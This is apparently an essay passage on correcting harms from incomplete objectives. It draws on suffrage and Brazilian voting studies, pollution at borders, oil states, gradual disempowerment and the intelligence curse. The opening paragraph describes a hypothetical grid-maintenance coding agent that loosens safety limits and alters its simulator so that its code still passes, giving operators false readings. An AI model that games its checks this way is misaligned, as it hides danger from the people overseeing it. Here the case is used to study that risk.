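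Their example of a catastrophe is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent loosens the limits and the number of cuts falls. It then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. The grid is now at risk of a much larger blackout, but both measures that might have warned the operators look better than before. As with the stuck gauge in the worked example, the operators get a false reading, but here the optimizer caused it.

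These results all concern a goal that someone sets in advance and never changes. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch a failure once they find it, and that an agent that keeps updating its goal from human feedback should do better. They leave open when such updating would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The paper therefore gives conditions under which people would badly need to correct the agent, but does not show that correction would fail.

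### The terms that nobody writes into a contract

Firms have pursued incomplete goals for centuries, mostly without driving everything those goals omit to its lowest possible level. Part of the explanation may be that people carry out those goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot earns a reward for each box and loses nothing for breaking the vase, so it ignores the vase. If an employer hired a person on the same terms, with a payment per box and no mention of vases, the person would walk around it.

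Courts and social norms add implied terms to a human worker's written contract. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and will probably also feel foolish or guilty. If a dispute arises over something the written contract doesn't mention, a court can decide what the parties should have done. Legal scholars have long emphasized how much contracts depend on these outside institutions, whereas economists often treat a contract as a complete set of incentives between two parties.

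Adding the word "vase" to the robot's objective would not solve the general problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment for people who are badly injured, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the injured might believe that breaking it would hurt their chances of recovery. The human worker handles such cases by predicting what the community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a similar ability to read the norms around them, whatever those are, because nobody could write them all down in advance.

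In the recommender example, a human employee whose contract mentions only revenue and engagement would still give some weight to diversity and well-being, because of norms and the threat of a lawsuit. The employee can also make the correction before any harm occurs, as the worker does by steering around the vase, which is sooner than any regulator could act. This weakens the argument from precedent. Firms pursuing profit never optimized a bare proxy as the model's robot does, because their employees were correcting for what it left out all along, though very unevenly.

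Economists have found another way to limit the damage from a contract that leaves things out. When a job includes one task that is easy to measure and another that is not, weakening the reward for the measurable task can keep the worker from neglecting the other. For the recommender, this would mean pushing less hard on revenue than the designers could. This simple precaution does not require measuring well-being, but a company whose rivals are pushing harder may not want to take it.

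Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think outside penalties will be difficult to transfer to AI, since a robot has no wages or career to lose. They see more promise in an equivalent of conscience, where the system predicts whether people would judge an action wrongful and, if so, counts that against taking it. Today's language models can often make this prediction, but the effect of a profit instruction in *The Profit Alignment Problem* suggests they may not give it enough weight.

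## Voting rights and child survival in the United States and Brazil

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who suffers the losses also controls the switch. Outside the model, an official usually controls it, and the people who suffer need to give that official a reason to use it, such as the threat of losing an election. Countries often grew richer as they extended the vote, so a fair test of how well that threat works requires people to gain the vote at a time largely unrelated to how fast their lives were already improving. Two studies of child health come fairly close to meeting this condition.

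### Women's suffrage, state by state

In American cities in 1900, about one child in five died before age five. By the late 1930s, that risk had fallen by 65%. Cleaner water, better food, pasteurized milk and new habits such as handwashing probably all contributed. Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, asked whether women's votes also contributed.

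American women gained the vote at different times in different states. The territory of Wyoming enfranchised them in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had given them at least some voting rights before the 19th Amendment extended the vote to women nationwide in 1920. Miller checked whether trends in child deaths and public spending changed in each state when its law took effect. The spread of germ theory could lower deaths across the country, but it would not by itself produce drops timed to each state's law.

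Legislators changed their behaviour almost immediately after the laws passed. Local public health spending rose suddenly and paid for large door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. The fall came entirely from infectious diseases that depend on hygiene. An earlier draft, Miller's *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (2006), lists these as diphtheria, meningitis and diarrhoeal disease. If the states with suffrage had simply been getting richer, child deaths from other causes would probably have fallen too.

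The campaigns taught parents to boil milk and water, wash their hands and food, breastfeed, and keep meat cold. In 1921, the Sheppard-Towner Act funded a federal version, giving the Children's Bureau more than a million dollars a year for five years. Over seven years, the programme visited more than 3 million homes and set up 2,978 permanent prenatal centres. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly out of "fear of being punished at the polls". Nobody yet knew how women would vote, so the expectation of punishment was enough to make Congress act.

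Some states may have cared more about women and children, which could have caused both the suffrage laws and the fall in deaths. Miller's best evidence against this is that the effect was about the same in states that chose women's suffrage and in states where the 19th Amendment imposed it. Child mortality was also not falling faster or slower just before the laws, and conditions in a state in 1900 did not predict when its law would come.

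Women's clubs may instead have produced the gains in child survival, with or without the vote. The same clubs often campaigned for both suffrage and child health. Miller found no link between the local strength of the largest federation of women's clubs and the date of a state's suffrage law, so the clubs do not easily explain the timing, though they may explain why the votes had so much effect. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians began catering to women's preferences once women could vote, but that some of this early success was later reversed.

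The draft also estimates that suffrage accounts for nearly 10% of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930. That share represents many children, and the timing suggests that political voice made a difference, but by this estimate about nine-tenths of the improvement had other causes.

### Brazil's voting machines

In Brazil the people concerned already had the right to vote, and the law required most of them to do so. But the paper ballot had only written instructions, and voters had to write down a candidate's name or five-digit number. In 1998 the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its legislature. Nearly a quarter of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. As a result, at least a quarter of the paper votes for state legislatures were blank or invalid.

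In the mid-1990s the electoral authority developed a voting machine with a keypad like a telephone's. The machine showed a photograph of the chosen candidate and warned voters if the number they entered matched no candidate. The authority mainly wanted to make counting faster and cheaper, and the head designer later called the drop in wasted votes a surprise. This strengthens the study, because the machines were not part of a wider plan to help the poor that might have raised health spending anyway.

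Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, used a shortage of these voting machines as a natural experiment. In 1998, Brazil had only enough for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. A town with 41,000 voters is much like a town with 40,000, so a sudden difference between towns on either side of the threshold is probably due to the machines. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

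At the threshold, the share of votes that counted jumped by about 12 percentage points, from roughly 78%, while turnout stayed the same. The jump was about 15 points in municipalities with high illiteracy and 9 points in the others. There was no jump at the same threshold in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

Fujiwara had to study whole states to measure the effect of the new votes, because the 1998 election chose state governments, which paid for a large part of public health care. Suppose 80% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the threshold, and 20% in another. The machines reach these voters in 1998 and the remaining 20% and 80% in 2002. If counted votes affect budgets, health spending should grow faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. A steady difference between urban and rural states could not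 produce this reversal, because it would affect spending growth in the same direction both times.

Health spending did follow this pattern. A full switch from paper to machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, a 34% increase spread over eight years. The average share rose from 7.9% to 12.3% over roughly this period, so the machines could explain about three-quarters of the growth. (For the American case, Fujiwara cites Miller's estimate that health-related spending rose by 36% in the year after suffrage and by 81% after five years.)

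Babies seem to have benefited too. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies weighing less than 2,500 grams at birth fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Fujiwara found no significant change for more educated mothers, who were more likely to use private care. Brazilians elect municipal governments in different years, and municipal health spending, as one would expect, did not follow the pattern.

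Brazil has only 27 states, so some of these estimates are shaky, though the spending result is strong. The result for prenatal visits is imprecise without extra controls, and leaving out the four states that used machines everywhere in 1998 reduces it to about 3 points. Total state spending did not clearly change, so the money for health came from elsewhere in the budget, mostly from "administration and planning". That could mean less waste, or cuts to something useful that the data do not show. Fujiwara therefore does not claim that people were better off overall.

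### How a vote becomes a clinic

The mechanism appears to be much the same in both countries. A group starts voting, or its votes start to count. Politicians expect those votes to matter at the next election and look for something the group wants. If a known remedy exists and the government can afford it, politicians fund it and the harm falls.

A politician who wants to win elections is like an optimizer with votes as its proxy objective, and the interests of people who cannot vote are omitted variables. Enfranchising them adds something they care about to the proxy, but the proxy remains incomplete. In Brazil, whatever "administration and planning" used to pay for may have been neglected next.

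This can work even when politicians do not change their minds, because voters can replace them. Brazil's voting machines seem to have helped left-wing parties somewhat, although that estimate weakens when Fujiwara looks only at towns very close to the threshold. Fujiwara does not try to separate the effect of new politicians from the effect of existing ones changing their policies. The speed of the American response suggests that at least some sitting legislators were reacting to the new voters.

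The mechanism saves lives only when an effective remedy exists. American women gained the vote soon after scientists had discovered that cheap habits could prevent deadly infections. A century earlier, the same electoral pressure could not have produced the same result. Even in Miller's period, some popular remedies did little. Anderson, Charles and colleagues, in *Estimating the Effects of Milk Inspections on Infant and Child Mortality, 1880-1910*, studied cities that hired inspectors to stop sellers from watering down or skimming milk. The estimated effects on child deaths were small and statistically insignificant, so a politician could have funded inspectors in good faith and won votes for it while saving very few lives.

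Voters also have to see some result. A mother can tell whether a clinic has opened nearby and how long she has to wait, but she can't observe a half-point fall in the rate of low-weight births. In a 2011 survey that Fujiwara cites, 57% of Brazilian women called waiting times or difficulty getting seen the main problem with public health care. A state legislator could address this fairly quickly by amending the budget to fund a team of health workers in a particular community. Fortunately, the service that voters could see also reduced low-weight births. When improving the visible result doesn't improve the real one, voters could reward officials for the wrong thing, as in Christiano's example of reported crime.

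Finally, the official has to control the cause of the harm. A mother in Brazil could vote against the state politicians who neglected her clinic, but she could do much less about sewage from an upstream town where she had no vote.

### Pollution at the county border

Brazil also provides a test of this last condition, because it has often redrawn its local borders. Generous federal subsidies and loose rules raised the number of municipalities from 4,124 to 5,507 between 1988 and 1996, according to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026). A constitutional amendment then nearly stopped municipalities from splitting.

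In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) call these municipalities counties and use the splits to study river pollution. A monitoring station stays in the same place when a border moves. After a split, some people downstream may no longer vote in the county that regulates polluters near the station, though the same dirty water still reaches them.

Their model shows why this matters. Pollution fades as it flows downstream, and each county counts only the harm to its own residents. In a simple version, people live evenly along a river of length 1. The harm a county counts from one unit of pollution released at point *x* is

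1 − e^−(*b* − *x*),

where *b* is the point at which the river leaves the county. If the county covers the whole river, *b* is 1, and a unit released at 0.4 counts as 0.45. If a new border appears at 0.5, the same unit counts as only 0.10. The people downstream suffer as much as before, but nearly four-fifths of the harm has dropped out of the official's calculation. The model therefore predicts that pollution will rise as a river nears its exit from a county, and rise faster the closer it gets.

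The data cover 372 pairs of stations between 1990 and 2007. Pollution is measured by biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen used up as organic matter in the water breaks down, which is high where there is a lot of sewage. Pollution rose by 1.5–3% for every kilometre closer a station was to the downstream border. In the main estimate, the rate was 1.4% per kilometre ten kilometres from the border and 2.0% at one kilometre. Each extra border a river crossed added about 3%.

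Counties can fine polluters and decide where people may build. Satellite images show that night-time lights grew more along the downstream stretches of a county's rivers, which suggests that officials allowed more settlement there, probably without proper sewers. The border effects were weaker where neighbouring counties could coordinate more easily. Brazil now encourages committees that bring together upstream and downstream users of a river.

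Counties do not split at random, and a growing town might both pollute more and want its own government. To address this, Lipscomb and Mobarak compared splits that moved the border a long way with splits that moved it only a little. They also did not find the same pattern in the years before a split. Their evidence is weaker for another prediction, that the upward trend in pollution breaks once the river enters the next county.

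Studies from the United States support the same conclusion. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman) estimates that water quality worsened by 4% because states that took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act did too little about pollution flowing to their neighbours. *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* (Hatfield and Kosec) finds that metropolitan areas divided among more local governments have dirtier air, which lowers house values by at least 3%.

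None of this proves that votes are the cause. When a county splits, it loses some residents as voters, but it also loses their taxes and its legal responsibility for them. EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers* presents a study of more than 3,000 township mergers in China between 2002 and 2008, which suggests that responsibility can be enough without votes. When a merger moved a polluting firm from the edge of a township to the middle, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher effective taxes. China's township leaders do not face competitive elections, so something else, perhaps land values or pressure from higher officials, must have made them care about the people nearby.

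The Brazilian effects are also modest. People downstream of a new border lost their vote in one county, but they could still vote for the state and national governments that set minimum environmental standards. People harmed by a company in a foreign country often can't appeal to a government with authority over both sides.

### Repair without votes

The children Miller and Fujiwara studied could not vote, but they benefited because their mothers could and because enough other people cared about them. Concern for non-voters can therefore help them a great deal, at least when they live with a voter.

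Experts were important too. A national association for preventing infant mortality formed in the United States in 1909. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, its first priority was to get every state to record births and deaths properly, so that people would know how many infants were dying. The association and its allies did work that led to the founding of the Children's Bureau in 1912, when women in most states still could not vote. In Britain, every local authority had to employ a Medical Officer of Health after 1872. *Infant mortality and social causality* describes how these officers and other public health professionals became some of the most prominent voices on urban poverty. Courts can also help people who have no vote. Scientists led the repair of the ozone layer before most of the people at risk had noticed anything wrong.

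These routes probably complemented voting more than they competed with it. Every American state had access to experts' discoveries about germs, but public money to spread this knowledge arrived suddenly after women gained the vote and gave politicians a reason to fund it.

Both voting studies are about public services, which is a bigger problem for the argument from precedent. The politicians were spending money they already controlled, and no company had to give up a profitable activity. A factory owner who earns $10 on every ton has a strong reason to fight a pollution tax, and can afford lobbyists. The river study is closer to a true externality, but most of the pollution there came from homes without sewers. So the evidence here is decent that votes can get a government to provide something, but much weaker that they can get it to restrain a powerful firm.

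The estimated size of the effects may also change. In a draft, Miller estimated that public health spending rose by roughly 20%, well below the published figures that Fujiwara cites. Econometricians have since found that common methods for studying laws passed at different times can give misleading results when effects grow over the years, as they did here. A new analysis might find a larger or smaller effect on child deaths.

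### If people keep only the vote

Advanced AI might leave people with the vote while making their labour and taxes less necessary. The Brazilian study is encouraging in one respect, because it suggests that votes have some influence beyond the economic power of the people who cast them. When poor Brazilians began voting on a keypad, more of their votes counted and health spending rose, though they had become no more useful to the economy.

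But the economy still needed those people's work, both before and after the voting machines arrived. Neither study can show how much voting helps people whose work nobody needs, or whether politicians would respect an election result if no strike or tax revolt could help enforce it. Some governments that depend on oil revenue come closer to that situation.

The vote itself also needs protecting. American suffragists had to win it through years of lobbying, street speeches and parades, without being able to vote themselves. Poor Brazilians had the legal right to vote, but many of their votes went uncounted because the ballot was badly designed, until an electoral authority fixed the problem more or less by accident. People with no other means of pressure would depend on others' goodwill to keep their votes counted and to let them organize.

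Even secure votes would be most useful for getting things like clinics, where the remedy is known, voters can see the result, and a local politician can pay for it. They would be less useful against an AI system that nobody knows how to fix, whose harm is hard to see, and whose owner answers to voters in another country.

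## Oil-funded governments and economies that may not need workers

Governments funded by oil are the closest historical example of rulers who can do without most people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income from owning something scarce. Oil sells for far more than it costs to extract, few people work on the wells, and the money goes straight to the treasury. Ross (2001) reports in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that oil sales have at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Libya.

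An ordinary government has to get people to pay taxes, and people can hide their income or move their business abroad. Many historians think demands for representation grew in England and France because monarchs kept trying to raise taxes. A ruler with enough oil can avoid that conflict. Ross describes other ways oil could protect an autocrat. The government can buy off opponents, keep independent groups from forming, or pay for more soldiers and police. Growth from oil may also leave most people without the education and specialized jobs that give workers leverage.

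### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. The statistical model relates a country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, to its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier. It controls for income, the earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of the population, the year, and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, where fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, lost about 1.5 points on Ross's democracy scale because of that dependence. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This fits the rentier argument, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers. The oil effect shrank but did not disappear when Ross allowed for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa being less democratic for other reasons.

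The reason oil had this effect was harder to work out. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes tended to be more democratic a year later, and accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. So even if all these mechanisms are real, they leave most of the effect unexplained. The link with taxes also faded within two or three years. These results give some support, but not a lot, to the idea that matters most for AI, which is that governments listen to people because they need their money.

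Comparing countries is also difficult because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each country only with its own past, a method known as country fixed effects. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant under this method. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied it to data going back as far as 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals hold back democracy. They also looked at 53 resource-reliant countries individually and concluded that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45.

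Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Countries produced very little oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until about 1970, a handful of international companies took most of the profit from oil produced in non-Western countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of countries with it. The effect after 1980 also appears with country fixed effects.

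Andersen and Ross also have a simpler objection to the 53 individual histories, which is that many oil states did become more democratic, but countries without oil democratized more. Looking only at the oil states is like judging a fertilizer by checking that the treated plants grew. A later study by Lall, which corrects for missing data, supports Andersen and Ross.

This timing suggests that having oil matters less than who collects the money from it. For now, AI profits go mainly to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Whether AI frees governments from depending on taxpayers will therefore depend partly on how much of those profits governments can tax or seize. If they can't get much, they may come to rely on the companies instead, which would give the companies the kind of leverage taxpayers used to have.

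Oil might destroy democracies or only help autocracies survive, and most studies do not separate the two effects. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) separates them using data from 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Greater dependence on resources made an autocracy less likely to become democratic, but it had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. Wiens, Poast and Clark argue that citizens of an established democracy can already watch how leaders spend resource revenue and can remove them. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when advanced AI arrives. But none of the ten most oil-dependent states on Ross's list was an established democracy, so few democracies have depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait.

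Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, are more sceptical, arguing that any such curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and Indonesia, another major producer, did so at the end of the century. In some regions, oil may even have helped new democracies last. Ross also narrows his earlier claim in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), arguing that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This seems reasonably well supported for the years since about 1980, but how far it applies outside the Gulf is disputed.

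### Why Norway is only a partial reassurance

Norway found a great deal of oil and stayed democratic. *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, by Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, argues that the oil helped the economy because Norway already had good institutions and because offshore drilling was so technically demanding that it encouraged productive work. Their earlier comparison of many countries, *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, found that resources raised national income where institutions favoured producers and lowered it where they favoured "grabbers".

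Norway's institutions also limit how much of the money politicians can spend to win the next election. The state saves its petroleum income in a fund that was worth about 20,500 billion kroner at the start of 2026. Under the country's fiscal guideline, governments should over time spend only the fund's expected real return, about 3% a year.

But Norway still needs its taxpayers. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* forecasts 1,560 billion kroner in taxes from the mainland economy, nearly three times the 557 billion forecast from petroleum. High energy prices can quickly change petroleum revenue. In May 2026, the Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* put the state's net cash flow from petroleum at 686 billion, up from 521 billion in the original budget. Mainland taxes would still be more than twice as large. Statistics Norway's *High and declining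 surplus* puts taxes and social contributions outside petroleum at just over 40% of mainland GDP in 2025, so oil has not made Norway a low-tax country.

Norway's government is slowly becoming less dependent on taxpayers. Money from its oil fund covers 26.8% of the 2026 budget, up from 21.5% two years earlier. Norway is still good evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall while most people work and pay tax, but it is much weaker evidence that those institutions would last if nobody needed their work.

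### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the rentier argument to a world where AI does most of the work. They do not assume that AI systems plot together or suddenly seize power. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
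2. People keep these systems fairly well aligned in two ways. They take explicit actions such as voting, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system can make the others worse, because money can buy political influence and political influence can bring in more money.
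6. If several systems go wrong together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The fourth claim describes the externality problem with a stronger optimizer. The third weakens the argument from precedent more, because it concerns the people who are supposed to repair the harm.

Explicit control covers deliberate attempts to steer a system, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit alignment is when a system serves people without anyone steering it, because it needs something from them. A coffee company may not care about its customers, but it makes coffee they like because they have money, and most of them have money because someone wants their labour. A government that wants a productive workforce and a strong army has a selfish reason to build schools. Kulveit and colleagues think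 people underrate implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

Explicit control often depends on the same need for people. Strikes and boycotts are deliberate, but a strike works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works only if the people boycotting have money to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues use two figures to show how much the American economy depends on ordinary people's work and spending. About 60% of GDP goes to workers, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. The figures overlap because workers spend much of what they earn. If AI took over the work, most of that 60% would go to the owners of the AI systems, and households could keep up their spending only if they got money some other way.

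In relative disempowerment, people lose economic influence but might still get richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while household spending only doubles. People can buy more, but consumer spending falls from 70% of the economy to 14%, so companies have much less reason to care what households want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. For example, if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, the cost of food and housing might triple while incomes only doubled, even if entertainment became almost free.

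People who lose economic influence can also lose influence over the rules. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can likewise use lobbying and campaign spending to oppose limits on doing so, then spend the resulting profits on more of the same. Workers who lose income also lose some of their ability to push back.

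Redistribution solves only part of the problem. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income so that nobody had to be poor. But citizens who had previously supported the state would now be supported by it, so they would depend on its goodwill more than ever while it depended on them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be protecting themselves from the economy by relying on a state under similar pressures.

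A state also needs people to enforce its decisions. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, especially one from their own towns. Even totalitarian governments have needed enough people willing to carry out orders. AI could remove that limit by taking over surveillance and some of the fighting, whereas rulers with oil still have to hire guards. So the record of rentier states may understate the danger, and it gives no direct evidence of what would happen if a government didn't need guards.

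### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue more narrowly in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and large companies invest in people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. Once AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to fund schools.

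This differs from gradual disempowerment in who ends up in control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that even presidents and chief executives could become figureheads as they hand more decisions to AI, and that AI could dominate culture too. Drago and Laine's argument holds even if a few humans remain firmly in charge and their AI systems obey every instruction. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is a failure of social alignment, like the factory owner's smoke.

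Drago and Laine expect AI to create worse incentives than oil does. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to develop people's skills for later, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to manage the industry and staff its offices, but AI and robots might eventually do those jobs too. And although oil exporters need foreign customers, companies and states in an automated economy could trade land, energy and computing power mostly with each other.

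Oil states have differed widely, however, in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had a single autocrat in power from the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omani children benefited from a form of political influence that did not depend on elections.

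Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a state with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and use cheap armed drones to stop it. They add that a ruler who shares wealth out of fear can stop once the fear passes. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to escape the curse. The findings of Wiens and colleagues fit that conclusion, at least for oil.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue for warning signs. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and they would worry if taxes on AI companies reached similar levels. This test is hard to interpret because Norway treats its people very well. A more informative measure might be the share of its budget a government would lose if most people stopped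 working.

### Wages may be a late warning

The long stability of the labour share supports the optimists, but almost all of that record predates capable AI. Claims about how AI will change the labour share are mostly predictions. *The Intelligence Curse* forecasts "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people at increasingly senior levels. A company can stop hiring junior staff without firing anyone, so young jobseekers would probably feel the effect before total wages changed much.

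Healthy wages would not show that workers' incomes are safe, either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified simulation in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, presumably because people become more valuable for a while in the jobs AI can't yet do, and then collapse before the last task is automated. Workers in that economy could get years of good pay rises shortly before losing most of their income.

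Workers can lose bargaining power even before AI replaces them. Suppose a strike would cost a company $10 million a day, and the company then buys an AI system that could do half of the strikers' work during a strike. A strike would now cost it about $5 million a day, although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Wage and employment statistics would not show the change, but the workers would be less likely to win a dispute about safety or pollution.

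### Could everyone live like a retiree?

Critics of these arguments point out that retirees already live on savings, investments and pensions instead of work, and that the law protects their property from people who could easily overpower them. If everyone owned part of an automated economy, they might all live this way. The economy could be so large that even a small share would make a person rich.

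David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered this objection in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He compared future humans to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He said humans might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grew around them, but would be in danger once land or energy became scarce and others began to see human households as a waste of resources. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

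Retirees are also a limited precedent, because most of them live among workers who have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. Those workers have a selfish reason to defend pensions, and they have bargaining power because employers and governments need them. In a fully automated economy, everyone would want to defend the payments they lived on, but nobody could threaten to stop work. People who lived entirely on investments would also find it harder to recover from losing them, since they could not earn more by working and might have nothing left.

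Only people who start with enough capital, or whose government gives them some, can live like the retiree. Securities rules keep most people from investing in many young private companies, where much of the new wealth may arise. The same rules would arguably restrict AI systems at least as much, which makes machines less likely to end up owning everything but does little for people who own nothing. The objection therefore works best as a proposal to spread ownership widely while ordinary people still have the power to insist on it.

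### Would obedient AI prevent it?

Tom Davidson, Carlier's co-author on the study of principals and agents, doubts that people would lose control in this way if AI systems did what their owners wanted. People could have capable AI advisers invest for them, follow politics and warn them when they were losing influence. They would also have strong reasons to hold on to power. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI or a small group of humans taking power from everyone else.

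Defenders of the paper reply that a government's AI systems might serve the institution, with officials merely approving what the systems propose. The British tax authority, for instance, still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. Davidson asks why officials would not notice this and change the systems' goals. And if the systems served the state, they should pursue its stated aims, which include protecting its people.

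The defenders' better answer is that competition could lead even a leader who sees the danger to delegate more to AI, because rival companies or countries are doing so and refusing means falling behind. Some leaders might also accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for life and left control to AI afterwards. Davidson agrees that competition could push people into handing control to AI systems that are not aligned well enough, but considers this a separate argument from the one about economies, states and cultures weakening each other.

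Davidson's objection is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power to obedient machines. It gives less reason to think that people could get harms repaired. If a few humans used obedient AI to take power from everyone else, the factory's neighbours would be as unable to make anyone stop the smoke as if the AI had taken power itself.

### What would people lose if they could still vote?

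Another complaint is that the word "control" is too vague. Even if most voters in a democracy wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre, they could not reliably make it happen, because courts, property rights and slow legislatures can prevent it, some for good reasons. If majorities can't command such systems today, AI may not be taking much control away from them.

Large majorities do have some power, though. If most voters cared enough, politicians would have a reason to pass a law, and the company would probably have to obey it. The correction loop also lets us ask whether people who suffer a specific harm can get someone to reduce it in time, which is a narrower question than whether "humanity" is in control. The studies of American and Brazilian voting show that researchers can sometimes measure this. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as the share of major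 corporate decisions that AI systems make and how complex laws have become, but they acknowledge that nobody has a good external standard for how well a whole society serves its people.

People might keep this power because the right to vote does not legally depend on having a job. Retired and unemployed people already vote, and the Brazilian study suggests that votes can matter regardless of the voters' economic usefulness. Established democracies have also survived large resource revenues. A government may have granted rights because it needed soldiers and workers, but voters, courts and officials can resist a later attempt to take those rights away.

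In the Wiblin interview, Duvenaud expects governments to face growing pressure to take that step. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, a government might restrict protest to keep functioning. It would also have less reason to let people move and organize freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work. Elections could continue, but every party that won might feel forced by foreign competition to keep automating. Duvenaud adds that people seldom vote directly on matters their government considers vital. The countries that built nuclear weapons, for example, did so without a referendum.

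Wiblin noticed a tension in this argument, in which the same people are politically weak and yet protest so effectively that the government has to suppress them. Both could be true at different times. People who have lost their jobs might still be able to organize, vote and block roads for a while, and a government might respond by sharing the wealth or by cracking down. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil. A country that waits until its people have lost their economic leverage would have to build such institutions with whatever influence those people have left.

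## The ozone layer and harms that cannot be undone

Strikes and elections played little part in the most successful environmental repair on record. In the 1980s, governments signed a treaty to cut back chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Few people had felt any harm by then. Fortunately, the ozone layer heals once the chemicals are gone, though it takes decades. If it didn't, the same treaty could only have stopped the damage from getting worse.

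### From a warning to a treaty

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, because they are stable, have low toxicity and do not burn. They put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was the problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom can then go through a cycle of two reactions:

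Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine to destroy another. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

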